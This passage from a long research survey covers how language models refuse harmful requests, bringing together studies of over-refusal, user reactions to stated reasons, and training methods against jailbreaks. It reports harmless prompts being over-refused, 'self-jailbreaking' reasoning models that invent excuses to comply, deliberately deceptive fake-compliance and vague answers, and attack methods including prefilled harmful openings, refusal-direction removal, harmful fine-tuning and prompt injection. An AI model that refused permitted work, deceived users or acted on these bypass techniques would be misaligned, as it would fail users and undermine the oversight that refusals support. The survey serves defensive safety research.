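Several follow-up tests support this account. In one, the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale. The phrase is friendly and contains no refusal, yet Llama's rate of answering harmless prompts fell from 71% to 44%, so a fixed opening can cause over-refusal whatever its wording. Using 15 different statements instead of the stock one helped Llama, but it still answered only 55% of harmless prompts, well below the rationale-only result.

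Another test used five alarming words. For each word, the researchers added refusal statements only to the roughly 51 training responses whose requests contained it. When they targeted "shoot", the share of new harmless prompts containing "shoot" that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%, while targeting the other words hardly changed it. When they targeted "money", compliance on harmless money questions fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when they targeted any of the other words, so most of the drop was not specific to "money".

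The researchers also blanked out one word of a prompt at a time and measured how much the model's certainty about its first token changed. They checked 79 harmless XSTest prompts by hand. For the rationale-only model, the influential words carried the meaning of the request in 78 cases. For the model trained on both parts, they did so in only 7 cases, and in 48 the influential word was alarming.

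The greater length of rationales doesn't explain the result. Llama still answered 74% of the harmless prompts after training on rationales cut to one sentence, about the length of the statements. Model size doesn't seem to explain it either. The same pattern appeared in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, which answered 75% and 79% of the harmless prompts after training on rationales alone, and 50% and 42% after training on both parts.

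The experiment's results are less certain to apply to commercial assistants. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the harmless prompts, more than any version in the table, so a full tuning process can reduce over-refusal in other ways. The jailbreak-style benchmarks were also fixed in advance, so they couldn't test the model against attackers who adapt to its replies.

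### How people react to a reason

A developer might want a model to explain its refusals for users' sake, even if the explanations made no difference to safety. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared several styles of refusal, some based on the model's lack of ability and others on a policy restriction. People found brief denials without a reason more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, than the other styles. They generally liked replies that diverted them to something else.

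In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the goodwill lost through a refusal can be recovered by giving a reason. They gave 480 Americans requests to make of a chatbot, asked them to imagine a harmless or malicious motive for each, and had them rate the replies on 7-point scales. The table shows how much lower each kind of reply was rated than a full answer.

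| Reply | Helpfulness | Transparency | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard refusal | −3.68 | −2.63 | −3.45 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −1.10 | −2.68 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.79 | −1.77 | −2.74 |
| Vague partial answer | −1.42 | −0.94 | −1.41 |

Giving a reason recovered 58% of the transparency lost to a hard refusal but only 16% of the helpfulness, which makes sense because a person who wanted instructions still doesn't have them.

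Participants liked the vague partial answers best, though these were the least candid of the four replies. The researchers wrote them to appear cooperative while leaving out anything specific enough to act on, and without mentioning that anything was missing. Participants also rated them the most transparent. People can't object to an omission they haven't noticed, so these ratings measure only how open a reply seems. A safe-completion can give similar help honestly, as GPT-5 did when it told the user that it was withholding the pyrotechnic details.

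In RLHF, a reward model trained on ratings like these could learn to prefer a disguised refusal to an open one. The five reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested didn't have this preference, and neither did GPT-4o as a judge. They often ranked the vague answer lowest, and several put hard refusals first when the motive was malicious. Still, a developer who collects new comparisons to make refusals more pleasant should tell the raters when an answer leaves something out.

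Participants with a malicious motive reacted worse to refusals than those with a harmless one, so explaining a refusal is unlikely to placate someone who is determined to get an answer. However, these participants were role-playing, and the researchers couldn't check how well they stayed in role.

Reasons for refusing also seem to lose their effect when refusals are common. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each, with correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, some refusals. When 2 of the 18 replies were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a 5-point scale. When 4 were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the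 false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

These refusals were due to a lack of knowledge, and people may react differently when a model refuses to avoid harm. If the pattern carries over, explanations can soften an occasional refusal but can't make up for frequent over-refusal.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The reasons in that experiment were made up. The researchers already had answers to the questions, and they alternated between two reasons for refusing, that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The reasons still raised satisfaction, at least when refusals were rare, and it made no difference which one people saw. People's approval is therefore a poor check on whether an explanation is true, and tuning a model on that approval would reward reasons that merely sound good.

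A stated reason can also be true without having caused the refusal. Counterfeiting is illegal whether or not its illegality influenced the model's response. One way to test a stated reason is to change the request so that the reason no longer applies. If the stated reason is possible harm, the model should answer a similar but harmless request.

Some of Kim and Kim's examples test this, though unintentionally. The Llama trained on both parts refused the balloon question, saying it could not give information on anything that might cause harm or damage, and it advised caution when handling balloons. When a user asked how to fix a cracked pipe, it replied that a language model has no physical ability to fix pipes, which is true but irrelevant, because the user wanted advice. Alarming words often had the most influence on this model's first token, so the reasons it gave were probably not always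 what caused its refusals.

This evidence comes from a lightly trained model, and the blanking test measured certainty about the first token rather than whether the model stopped refusing. These results are weak evidence about how a reasoning model such as GPT-5 behaves. A developer could in principle compare such a model's stated reason with its private reasoning, but OpenAI's safe-completion training does not include this check.

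More is known about which reasons current models give. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. They sorted the refusals by whether the model gave no reason, claimed it was unable to help, cited its rules, or said the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. Most models mainly gave the last kind of reason, which the researchers call ethics-based.

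Li and colleagues point out that an ethical reason for refusing places responsibility on the user for asking, while a reason based on rules places it on the company that wrote them. They worry that moral criticism may shame or provoke people in sensitive situations. OpenAI had a similar concern when it used rule-based rewards to penalise judgemental refusals.

The two kinds of reason also imply different things about why the model refused. "My guidelines don't allow this" is often close to the cause, since developers train models to refuse according to their policies. "This is wrong" presents the refusal as the model's own moral judgement. Both can be true, because developers write many of these policies to prevent harm. Li and colleagues classified only what the models wrote, so their results can't show which reason caused a refusal.

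### What an attacker learns from a refusal

Even an accurate explanation could make a model less secure. An attacker who is refused learns that the attempt failed and can revise it. Automated attacks do this quickly. One language model writes a request, another scores the reply, and the first uses the score to write a better request. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary refusals therefore help such attacks.

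An appendix to their paper reports how many attempts an automated attack needed to get past a filter that screened incoming requests. Of 100 sampled attacks, 12 succeeded at the first attempt, 26 by the second, 36 by the third, 80 by the fourth and all 100 by the fifth. The researchers describe these as successful attacks, so the total had to reach 100 and does not measure how often attacks succeed overall.

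The timing of the successes is more informative. The five attempts produced 12, 14, 10, 44 and 20 new successes, so the fourth was clearly better than the first three. If each request had a fixed chance of success at every attempt, the number of new successes would fall or stay level, because the easiest requests would tend to succeed early. However, the experiment can't show how much the refusals contributed to the improvement, because it had no comparison group of attackers who revised their requests without seeing the replies. Some of the improvement may have come from making the requests more elaborate each time.

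An explanation might give an attacker useful information. A reply that reveals only success or failure carries at most 1 bit. If a refusal also names one of eight equally likely objections, it can carry up to log₂ 8 = 3 further bits. But much of that information may be useless. A would-be counterfeiter gains nothing from being told that counterfeiting is illegal. A reason that reveals how the model recognised a disguised request is more useful, because it shows the attacker what to change.

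A developer can therefore have the model explain why a request is harmful without revealing how it was detected. For example, when o1 refused the coded request for advice on evading the police, it could have named evading the police as the problem and revealed little else. A stated reason that isn't the real cause might waste an attacker's time, but that is a weak argument for inaccurate explanations.

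The appendix doesn't separate explained refusals from hard ones, so it is evidence about refusals in general. Kim and Kim varied the explanation, but their jailbreak-style prompts were fixed and no attacker read the replies. A direct test would run the same automated attack against two systems that refuse the same requests, one with reasons and one without, and count the attempts needed to succeed against each. Without this comparison, the claim that reasons help attackers is plausible but unmeasured.

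### Misleading the attacker

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, ProAct, fakes a successful jailbreak. When the main model refuses a request on safety grounds, a second model receives a short summary of the topic and writes a reply that appears to comply but contains nothing usable, such as meaningless symbols presented as coded instructions. A third model judges whether the reply looks harmful, and the second revises it until it does or the attempts run out. If the attacker's scoring model also judges the reply harmful, the attack stops.

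The researchers tested ProAct with four automated attacks and four sets of harmful requests. On average, the attacks' success rate fell by 54 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini, 26 for Llama-3-8B and 11 for GPT-5-mini, which was already more resistant. The strongest attack, which works through a conversation, still succeeded on 69% of one set of requests against Llama with ProAct, down from 79% without it. Adding ProAct to a filter on GPT-4.1-mini's answers cut that attack's success rate to 2% or less on every set.

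These tests favoured the defence. By default, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the attacks, judged their success and ran the parts of ProAct, so the defence could test its fake replies on the same model that would judge them. Zhao and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to score 100 of the fake replies, and it gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for compliance, so the fakes can deceive a stronger judge too. But none of the four attacks was designed to get around ProAct. An attacker who knows about it could continue after an apparent success. ProAct is also better suited to stopping automated searches than people, because a person who needs working instructions will notice that a string of symbols is useless.

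The larger problem is that ProAct could mislead users who meant no harm. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and these users would then receive nonsense presented as an answer instead of an explanation they could dispute. The researchers reported no loss of usefulness, but they measured it with a benchmark of instructions about things like word counts and formatting, which models have little reason to refuse. A test such as XSTest would have been more relevant.

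Requests about self-harm are a more serious case, because a system that faked compliance would give someone in crisis what looked like instructions.

The vague partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested are a milder form of the same deception, since a user could mistake them for complete advice. If people know that an assistant sometimes fakes its answers, they have less reason to trust the genuine ones. Faking answers might be defensible against an account with a long record of automated attacks, but a refused request alone is weak grounds for deceiving someone.

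A provider can also use refusals as feedback without deception. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) place a small model in front of the main one to rewrite each incoming prompt. When the main model refuses, the system treats the prompt as harmful and updates the small model so that the main model also refuses similar prompts. The attacker's next attempt often differs only slightly from the last, so this update can help block it.

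A run of near-identical prompts could push the small model too far in one direction. To prevent this, the researchers split each update g into a part that repeats the direction of earlier updates, g∥, and a part that is new, g⊥. They then apply

g′ = λg∥ + g⊥

with λ = 0.01, so the repeated part counts for only 1% of its original size.

In a test against one automated attack, Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gave a harmful-response score of 0.67 with no defence. Rewriting the prompts reduced the score to 0.40, and learning during the attack reduced it further to 0.23. Users still received real refusals.

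The method can itself cause over-refusal, because a mistaken refusal teaches the system to refuse similar harmless prompts. Kaneko and colleagues counter this by continuing to train on a sample of prompts already labelled harmful or harmless. Their system recognises refusals by searching for 208 stock phrases, so it could miss the rationale-only refusals that reduced over-refusal in Kim and Kim's experiment. A provider could instead use a language model to recognise refusals, as ProAct does, without adopting ProAct's fake answers.

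## Why trained refusals fail and how training can strengthen them

Kaneko and colleagues' defence learns from the main model's refusals, so it cannot learn from attacks the model never refuses. To stop such attacks, developers have to strengthen the refusals themselves. Trained refusals fail for several reasons, and researchers have designed training methods to address each one. They tested these methods on open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters.

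### Competing aims and uneven coverage

In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two causes of jailbreaks that researchers still cite. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as competition between helpfulness and harmlessness, and a difference in how widely safety training and a model's abilities generalise.

A model's training to follow instructions competes with its training to refuse some of them, because both shape the same weights. An attacker can surround a harmful request with a role to play, a persuasive justification or a long, friendly conversation. The request is still harmful, but the prompt now resembles many others for which training rewarded cooperation.

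Safe-completion training reduces this conflict, but only for the kinds of prompt included in training. During pretraining, a model learns to read many languages, computer code and simple ciphers. Its safety training covers far fewer forms, so it may understand a disguised request well enough to answer it without having learned to refuse it in that form. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) lists ciphers, less widely used languages and code among the disguises that have got past safety training.

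### Training the same refusal for plain and disguised requests

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a disguised harmful request the same way it responds to the plain version. In the simplest form, researchers record the model's refusal of the plain request and fine-tune the model to give that refusal to the disguised one.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model learn from its own current answers instead. They start with two copies of the model. The student receives the disguised request and writes an answer. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, receives the plain request and writes nothing. It only calculates how probable each token of the student's answer would have been after the plain request. For each token y_t, the researchers compute

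δ_t = log π_student(y_t | disguised request, earlier tokens) − log π_teacher(y_t | plain request, earlier tokens)

and train the student to reduce the gap. Suppose the student gives a 50% probability to a token that begins to comply, and the teacher gives it 0.1%. The gap is ln(0.5 / 0.001), or about 6.2, so training pushes the student strongly away from that token. If both give 90% to the first token of an apology, the gap is zero and nothing changes. The student writes new answers at every step, so training keeps correcting the mistakes it currently makes.

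The researchers trained on 100 harmful requests disguised with role play and invented scenarios. On new requests with fixed disguises, both forms of consistency training cut the share that got harmful answers from between 32% and 38% to 4% or less.

They then ran an adaptive attack. For each defended model, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model, rewarded for getting harmful answers from that target. For each of 83 new requests, the attacker had eight sessions of up to five attempts. The table gives the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded at least once, and scores on three tests of ability.

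| Model and training | Requests broken | Science | Maths | Following instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, no added training | 95% | 41% | 89% | 84% |
| Recorded refusals | 17% | 39% | 88% | 45% |
| Own answers | 0% | 43% | 89% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B, no added training | 100% | 57% | 81% | 84% |
| Recorded refusals | 12% | 17% | 57% | 77% |
| Own answers | 1% | 38% | 59% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no added training | 94% | 63% | 91% | 74% |
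| Recorded refusals | 0% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Own answers | 0% | 58% | 88% | 62% |

Training on the model's own answers stopped nearly all of these attacks, but not every model showed the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title. Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points in both science and maths, and all three models became worse at following instructions. Training on recorded refusals also gave gpt-oss-20b a perfect defence score, but left it with little remaining capability.

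The attacker started from examples of the same role-play style that the defence had trained on. The result is good evidence that refusals carry over to new role-play disguises, but it isn't evidence about ciphers or uncommon languages, where uneven coverage is likely to matter most.

The effect on over-refusal is also unclear. Every jailbreak training pair called for a refusal, so a model could learn to refuse harmless fiction too. Han and colleagues write that training gpt-oss-20b on recorded refusals caused much more over-refusal than training it on its own answers. Their main measurements of over-refusal come from a separate experiment on safety warnings, in which one of three models became noticeably worse at handling harmless prompts.

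The same method helps against a milder form of pressure. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, untreated models chose it 15.4% of the time on average. After consistency training on such questions, they chose it 8.1% of the time.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Even when a model has learned to refuse many kinds of request, its refusals can depend almost entirely on how its answers start. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. When they gave Llama 2's chat model 330 harmful requests, 96% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

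To find out how far into an answer safety training reaches, they compared tuned chat models with the base models they came from. They used a jailbroken model to produce a harmful answer to each request, then fed these answers to both models one token at a time. At each position, they measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using a quantity called KL divergence:

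D = Σ p_tuned(v) · ln[ p_tuned(v) / p_base(v) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and D is zero when the predictions are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that refuses and one that complies. If the tuned model gives the refusing token a probability of 99% at the start of an answer and the base model gives it 10%, D is about 2.2. If those probabilities are 50% and 45% later in the answer, D is about 0.005.

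For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the tuned model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

A model that has begun to comply with a harmful request tends to continue, because models learn in pretraining that the rest of a text usually fits its opening, and safety training has barely changed their predictions for the middle of a harmful answer. When Qi and colleagues supplied progressively more of a harmful answer's opening, the share of harmful responses from the safety-tuned models rose from near zero to over 50%. Conversely, Llama 2's base model answered 69% of the harmful requests, but only 2% when the researchers started its answer with an apology and a refusal.

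Ordinary tuning does little to teach a model to refuse after it has begun to comply. People who write demonstrations don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only answers that the model being trained writes, so if that model begins to comply once in 10,000 answers, training almost never penalises what comes next. Many automated searches exploit this by looking only for an input that makes a compliant opening likely.

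Trained refusals seem to fail even when the model has information about the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signals of harm grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. However, these signals are strong only at the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and much weaker at the tokens of the answer itself, where the model would have to act on them.

### Teaching a model to stop partway through an answer

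Qi and colleagues proposed adding training examples that start with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. Preference training can also have a deeper effect when it is done in stages. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares this approach with standard training on preferred and rejected answers. Averaged over three models, staged training suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard training. The models trained in stages were also better at resisting attacks in which the attacker supplied the start of the answer.

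Yuan, Jiao and colleagues developed a more thorough version of the first idea, called decoupled refusal training. They had noticed that models rarely refuse once they have started a harmful answer. Across 800 attack prompts, the chat version of Llama 3 8B refused 478 times within its first five tokens and only twice after that.

Each of their training examples contains a harmful request q, a safe answer r and a harmful answer h. The model learns by minimising

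L = −log P(r | q, first k tokens of h) − Σ log P("sorry" | q, first t − 1 tokens of h)

The first part cuts off the harmful answer at a random point and trains the model to continue with the safe answer. The second part is summed over every position t in the harmful answer and trains the model to make "sorry" the next token at each one. A harmful answer of 300 tokens therefore trains the model to stop at 300 points, instead of the single point used in the first part. The harmful text is only context, so the model doesn't learn to write it.

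The researchers trained models on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary instructions, then tested them with six attacks that included role play, disguise and automated search. Llama 3 70B gave harmful answers to an average of 70.6% of harmful requests after ordinary safety training and 8.8% after decoupled refusal training. The method reduced the figure for Meta's own chat version of the model from 34.9% to 2.2%. Average scores for maths, knowledge and general helpfulness fell by half a point for Llama 3 70B and by about 2 points for the chat version.

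Practising at every position was particularly important against an attack that hides a harmful request in a programming task. The attack succeeded on 86% of requests after ordinary safety training, 88% when only the random cut-offs were added, and 21.5% when training included both the cut-offs and practice at every position. The harm in this attack becomes apparent only as the model writes, so a model that decides whether to refuse at the first token decides too early.

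The method greatly increased over-refusal. The model's refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 borderline XSTest examples to the training data reduced refusals of the remaining prompts to 18.0%, but raised the average attack success rate from 8.8% to 13.2%. This is a good trade-off, but the training and test prompts both came from XSTest, so the improvement may be smaller for other harmless requests.

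This method has had little testing against adaptive attacks. The researchers designed one test to get around the learned apology, using the same fixed opening for every request, and the model stayed safe each time. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks remain possible. They also trained and tested only on single exchanges, so they don't know whether the method works in long conversations.

### Harmful answers behind a refusal

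Yuan, Jiao and colleagues ran their main tests with greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token. A model can refuse every request under this setting while still giving harmful alternatives a substantial probability. Kapoor and colleagues call the total probability of those alternatives harmful reachability. For a request x, it is

H = Σ p(y | x)

where the sum covers every continuation y, up to a fixed length, that a judge labels harmful.

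Suppose a model starts its response with a refusal 80% of the time and with compliance 20% of the time, and 90% of the compliant openings lead to harmful responses. Greedy decoding always produces the refusal, so the attack success rate is 0%, but harmful reachability is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

There are far too many possible continuations to check them all, so the researchers followed at most the two most probable tokens at each step and looked eight tokens ahead. This gives no more than 2⁸ = 256 continuations per prompt. Another language model judged which of these were harmful. The total leaves out any harmful continuations on less probable paths.

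They applied the measure to four small open models and 100 harmful requests. They also put each request into 18 fixed jailbreak templates, using methods such as role play and hypothetical framing, and recorded the highest reachability any template produced.

| Model | Plain requests answered, greedy decoding | Reachability, plain requests | Reachability, worst template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
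| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 |

An ordinary test on plain requests would rate these models as equally safe, although Mistral's harmful reachability was about 100 times Llama's. But low reachability on plain requests doesn't guarantee resistance to attack. The two Qwen models looked almost as safe as Llama on plain requests, but did worse than Mistral once the researchers added the templates. Developers who use this measure should therefore apply it to disguised requests as well.

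Reachability also predicts real behaviour fairly well. The researchers took 540 combinations of request and template, sampled 100 full answers per combination from each model, and had a different classifier judge them. Combinations with higher reachability generally produced more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The measure's main weakness is that eight tokens is very short, so a judge might label an opening harmful when the model would have refused a sentence later. This could make a model with decoupled refusal training look less safe than it is.

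### Giving a model several ways to refuse

Kapoor and colleagues measured how easily a refusal fails, but did not identify what fails inside the model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) argues that refusals often have a single point of failure. This is the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations that largely controls whether it refuses. Six attacks all weakened it, by as much as 83%. When Coalson and Hong removed it from Llama 3 8B, the model gave harmful responses to 92% of plain harmful requests.

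Engineers describe a safety system as fail-open if a partial failure leaves it unprotected, and fail-closed if a partial failure makes it stop. Many train brakes are fail-closed, because a loss of air pressure applies them. Coalson and Hong try to make refusals work in a similar way by training a model to refuse through several independent mechanisms. They repeat three steps ten times:

- Find the direction that currently has the most control over refusal.
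- Remove that direction, and every direction found in earlier rounds, from the model's activations on harmful requests.
- Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests without them, while keeping its answers to 4,700 harmless prompts close to the original model's.

The removal step replaces each activation vector h with

h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. This subtracts the part of h that lies along any of them. The model can't refuse by its old methods during training, so it has to develop another.

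For Llama 3 8B, this produced redundancy. Removing all ten directions from the fail-closed model raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to only 1%. Removing all ten raised the rate to 97% in a comparison model, which had been trained with only the newest direction removed in each round. The fail-closed model still depended partly on single directions, since a new search found one whose removal led to harmful responses on 17% of requests.

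The researchers tested five models with six attacks. The table shows the average share of responses that were harmful. It also shows the share of 50 harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered, all of which resemble harmful prompts.

| Model | Harmful responses before | After | Look-alikes answered before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
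| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

For three of the attacks, the researchers ran a new automated search against each defended model, so these attacks could adapt to the defence. The others used persuasion or fixed forms of disguise. One of those disguises still succeeded in 21.5% of attempts on Gemma 2 9B.

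After fail-closed training, an average of 1.6% of responses were harmful across all five models. The next-best method, which trains a model to withstand deliberate disturbances to its activations, had a rate of 2.1%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Fail-closed training led to less over-refusal, with its models answering 80% of the look-alikes on average, compared with 61% for the other method and 92% before either kind of training. Coalson and Hong report 88.5% for harmless prompts, but that average includes ordinary instructions, which models rarely refuse. They also trained on 200 other XSTest prompts, as Yuan, Jiao and colleagues did. Average accuracy on general tests fell by half a point.

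The researchers also tested the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues proposed. These made Llama 3 8B much more resistant to attack, but it then answered only 26% of the harmless look-alikes. On a newer model, Granite 4.1 8B, another rival method led to fewer harmful responses than fail-closed training did (0.7% against 1.9%), but the model answered just 38% of the look-alikes, compared with all of them after fail-closed training.

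A model with several refusal mechanisms may still continue a harmful answer that has been started for it. Given the opening of such an answer, fail-closed Llama 3 8B gave harmful responses at least 83.5% of the time. The other models improved, and three of them gave harmful responses in no more than 5.5% of cases. Repeated attempts can also still succeed. With up to 7,200 randomly altered attempts per request, an attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 98% of requests before fail-closed training and 14% after it.

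### How reasoning training can erode refusals

Coalson and Hong tested no reasoning models, and they note that such models may refuse through different mechanisms. Training a model to reason can also damage the refusals it already has.

Further training is a known way to remove refusals on purpose. Qi and colleagues studied an attack that trains Llama 2's chat model on 100 harmful examples. Six updates to the weights raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed its predictions for the first few tokens the most. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that training with no harmful content can have a similar effect.

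One study tested open models that developers had trained to reason about maths, science or code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, none of which used role play, disguise or any other attempt at manipulation. Afterwards, they gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of them.

In many cases, the models' reasoning included a justification for complying. When a user asked for help stealing customers' credit card details from a shop, one model's reasoning suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. In other cases, the reasoning treated a request as hypothetical or educational. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found that it accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers.

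The models could still identify harmful requests. When the researchers asked them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models labelled them unsafe 95% to 99% of the time. The excuses don't seem to have come directly from the training data. Yong and Bach searched one model's training examples for common phrases such as "maybe the user" and found none.

To test whether the excuses had any effect, the researchers had the model rewrite the sentence containing the excuse in 102 cases until the excuse was gone. The original sentences shifted the model's activations towards compliance and away from recognising harm, while the rewritten ones had almost no effect. Some of the reasoning therefore contributed to the decision rather than only justifying it afterwards.

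Reasoning made o1 better at refusing, but OpenAI had trained it to reason about safety policies. Yong and Bach found that a small amount of similar training could protect other models. They retrained one 7-billion-parameter model on its original 1,000 reasoning examples plus 50 safety reasoning examples from STAR-1. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests on two benchmarks and lost no ability in science or maths.

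About 37% of the retrained model's safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse, but the model refused anyway. Its activations suggested that it had become less compliant in general, which could also make it refuse more harmless requests. Yong and Bach's main experiments didn't measure over-refusal. They also used plain harmful requests, so they don't show whether 50 examples would be enough against an adaptive attacker.

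## Steering with instructions, control codes and refusal tokens

The training methods described so far fix the same refusals for every customer, so a games studio that wants fight scenes and a primary school that doesn't would need separately tuned models. Steering lets one model serve both. In its simplest forms, the operator (the company that builds an application on the model) adds text to the model's input or reads a text signal in its output. The model has learned in training how that text or signal relates to its answer.

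### Control codes and attribute labels

The control codes that Ouyang and colleagues wanted to combine with RLHF in 2022 were already three years old. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text. They put a label at the start of each passage to show where it came from, such as Wikipedia, product reviews or horror stories. An ordinary language model learns the probability of a text x, but CTRL learned the probability of x given a code c:

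p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) · …

The control code affects every token, including the first. The operator picks a code at run time and can also supply an opening. Given the opening "A knife", the model produced a scene with a scream and a spider under the horror code, and a satisfied customer's four-star rating under the review code.

Labelling data by origin takes little work because developers already know where it came from, but these labels don't separate good answers from bad ones. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) used ratings instead in *SteerLM*. They trained one model to rate answers from 0 to 9 on seven attributes, including helpfulness, toxicity and humour, and used it to label a large set of conversations. They then fine-tuned a second model to write each answer given the prompt and its ratings. This model wrote new answers with quality set to 9, the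 first model rated them, and the researchers did another round of training on the rated answers.

Bad answers stay in the training data, labelled as bad. At run time, the operator sets a number for each attribute. For their main tests, the researchers set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a label v on a perfectly trained model:

P(y | x, v) = P(v | x, y) · P(y | x) / P(v | x)

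Suppose 30% of the training answers to some kind of prompt are abusive (all these figures are invented). If 90% of the polite answers and 5% of the abusive ones are rated 0 for toxicity, setting toxicity to 0 reduces the abusive share to about 2%. If 0.1% of the polite answers and 50% of the abusive ones are rated 9, setting toxicity to 9 raises the abusive share above 99%. The training that makes answers safer at low toxicity settings therefore also makes them more dangerous at high settings.

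SteerLM's actual control was much weaker. On 100 prompts that had previously drawn very inappropriate replies, its answers averaged 0.063 on a toxicity classifier at the lowest setting and 0.104 at the highest. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original method doesn't explicitly enforce the requested values, and describes a version with extra training to bring answers closer to them. Researchers have since moved this kind of conditioning into pretraining. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), the training signals come from the text itself, and an operator can steer towards a concept by describing it or giving examples.

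Dong and colleagues recognised that malicious users could make the model's responses more toxic. They suggested letting users control only some attributes unless they can show an acceptable reason to control more.

### Ranking instructions by who wrote them

Most operators now steer models with ordinary sentences in the system prompt, but users can also give the model instructions. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that many attacks succeed because models often give a user's text the same priority as the operator's. An assistant may also obey a command in a document it reads, such as a web page. Planting such a command is known as prompt injection.

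Researchers at OpenAI ranked the system prompt above user messages, and user messages above anything returned by a tool such as a search engine. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales assistant should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but should not agree to sell a car for a dollar.

They made training examples with compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different priority levels and trained the model to write the full poem. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed otherwise. They treated every instruction found while browsing as conflicting.

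In 2024, this training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% against kinds of attack left out of the training data, including jailbreaks. It worked far better than explaining the ranking in the system prompt. However, the model became more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resembled attacks, and the researchers expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

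OpenAI later added a rank for application developers between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a process of elimination. Start with B₀, the set of all possible answers, and go down the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of answers that satisfies the instructions at rank i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any answer satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

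Suppose the system message says to keep a PIN secret. If the user asks for a reply in French, the allowed replies are those in French that don't reveal the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, no allowed reply satisfies the request, so the request has no effect.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a password secret. A second model repeatedly wrote conflicting messages, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. Some tasks penalised refusal, so the model couldn't succeed by declining everything. Across 16 tests, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its science and maths scores stayed about the same, but its win rate against o1 on typical chat questions fell from 71% to 66%.

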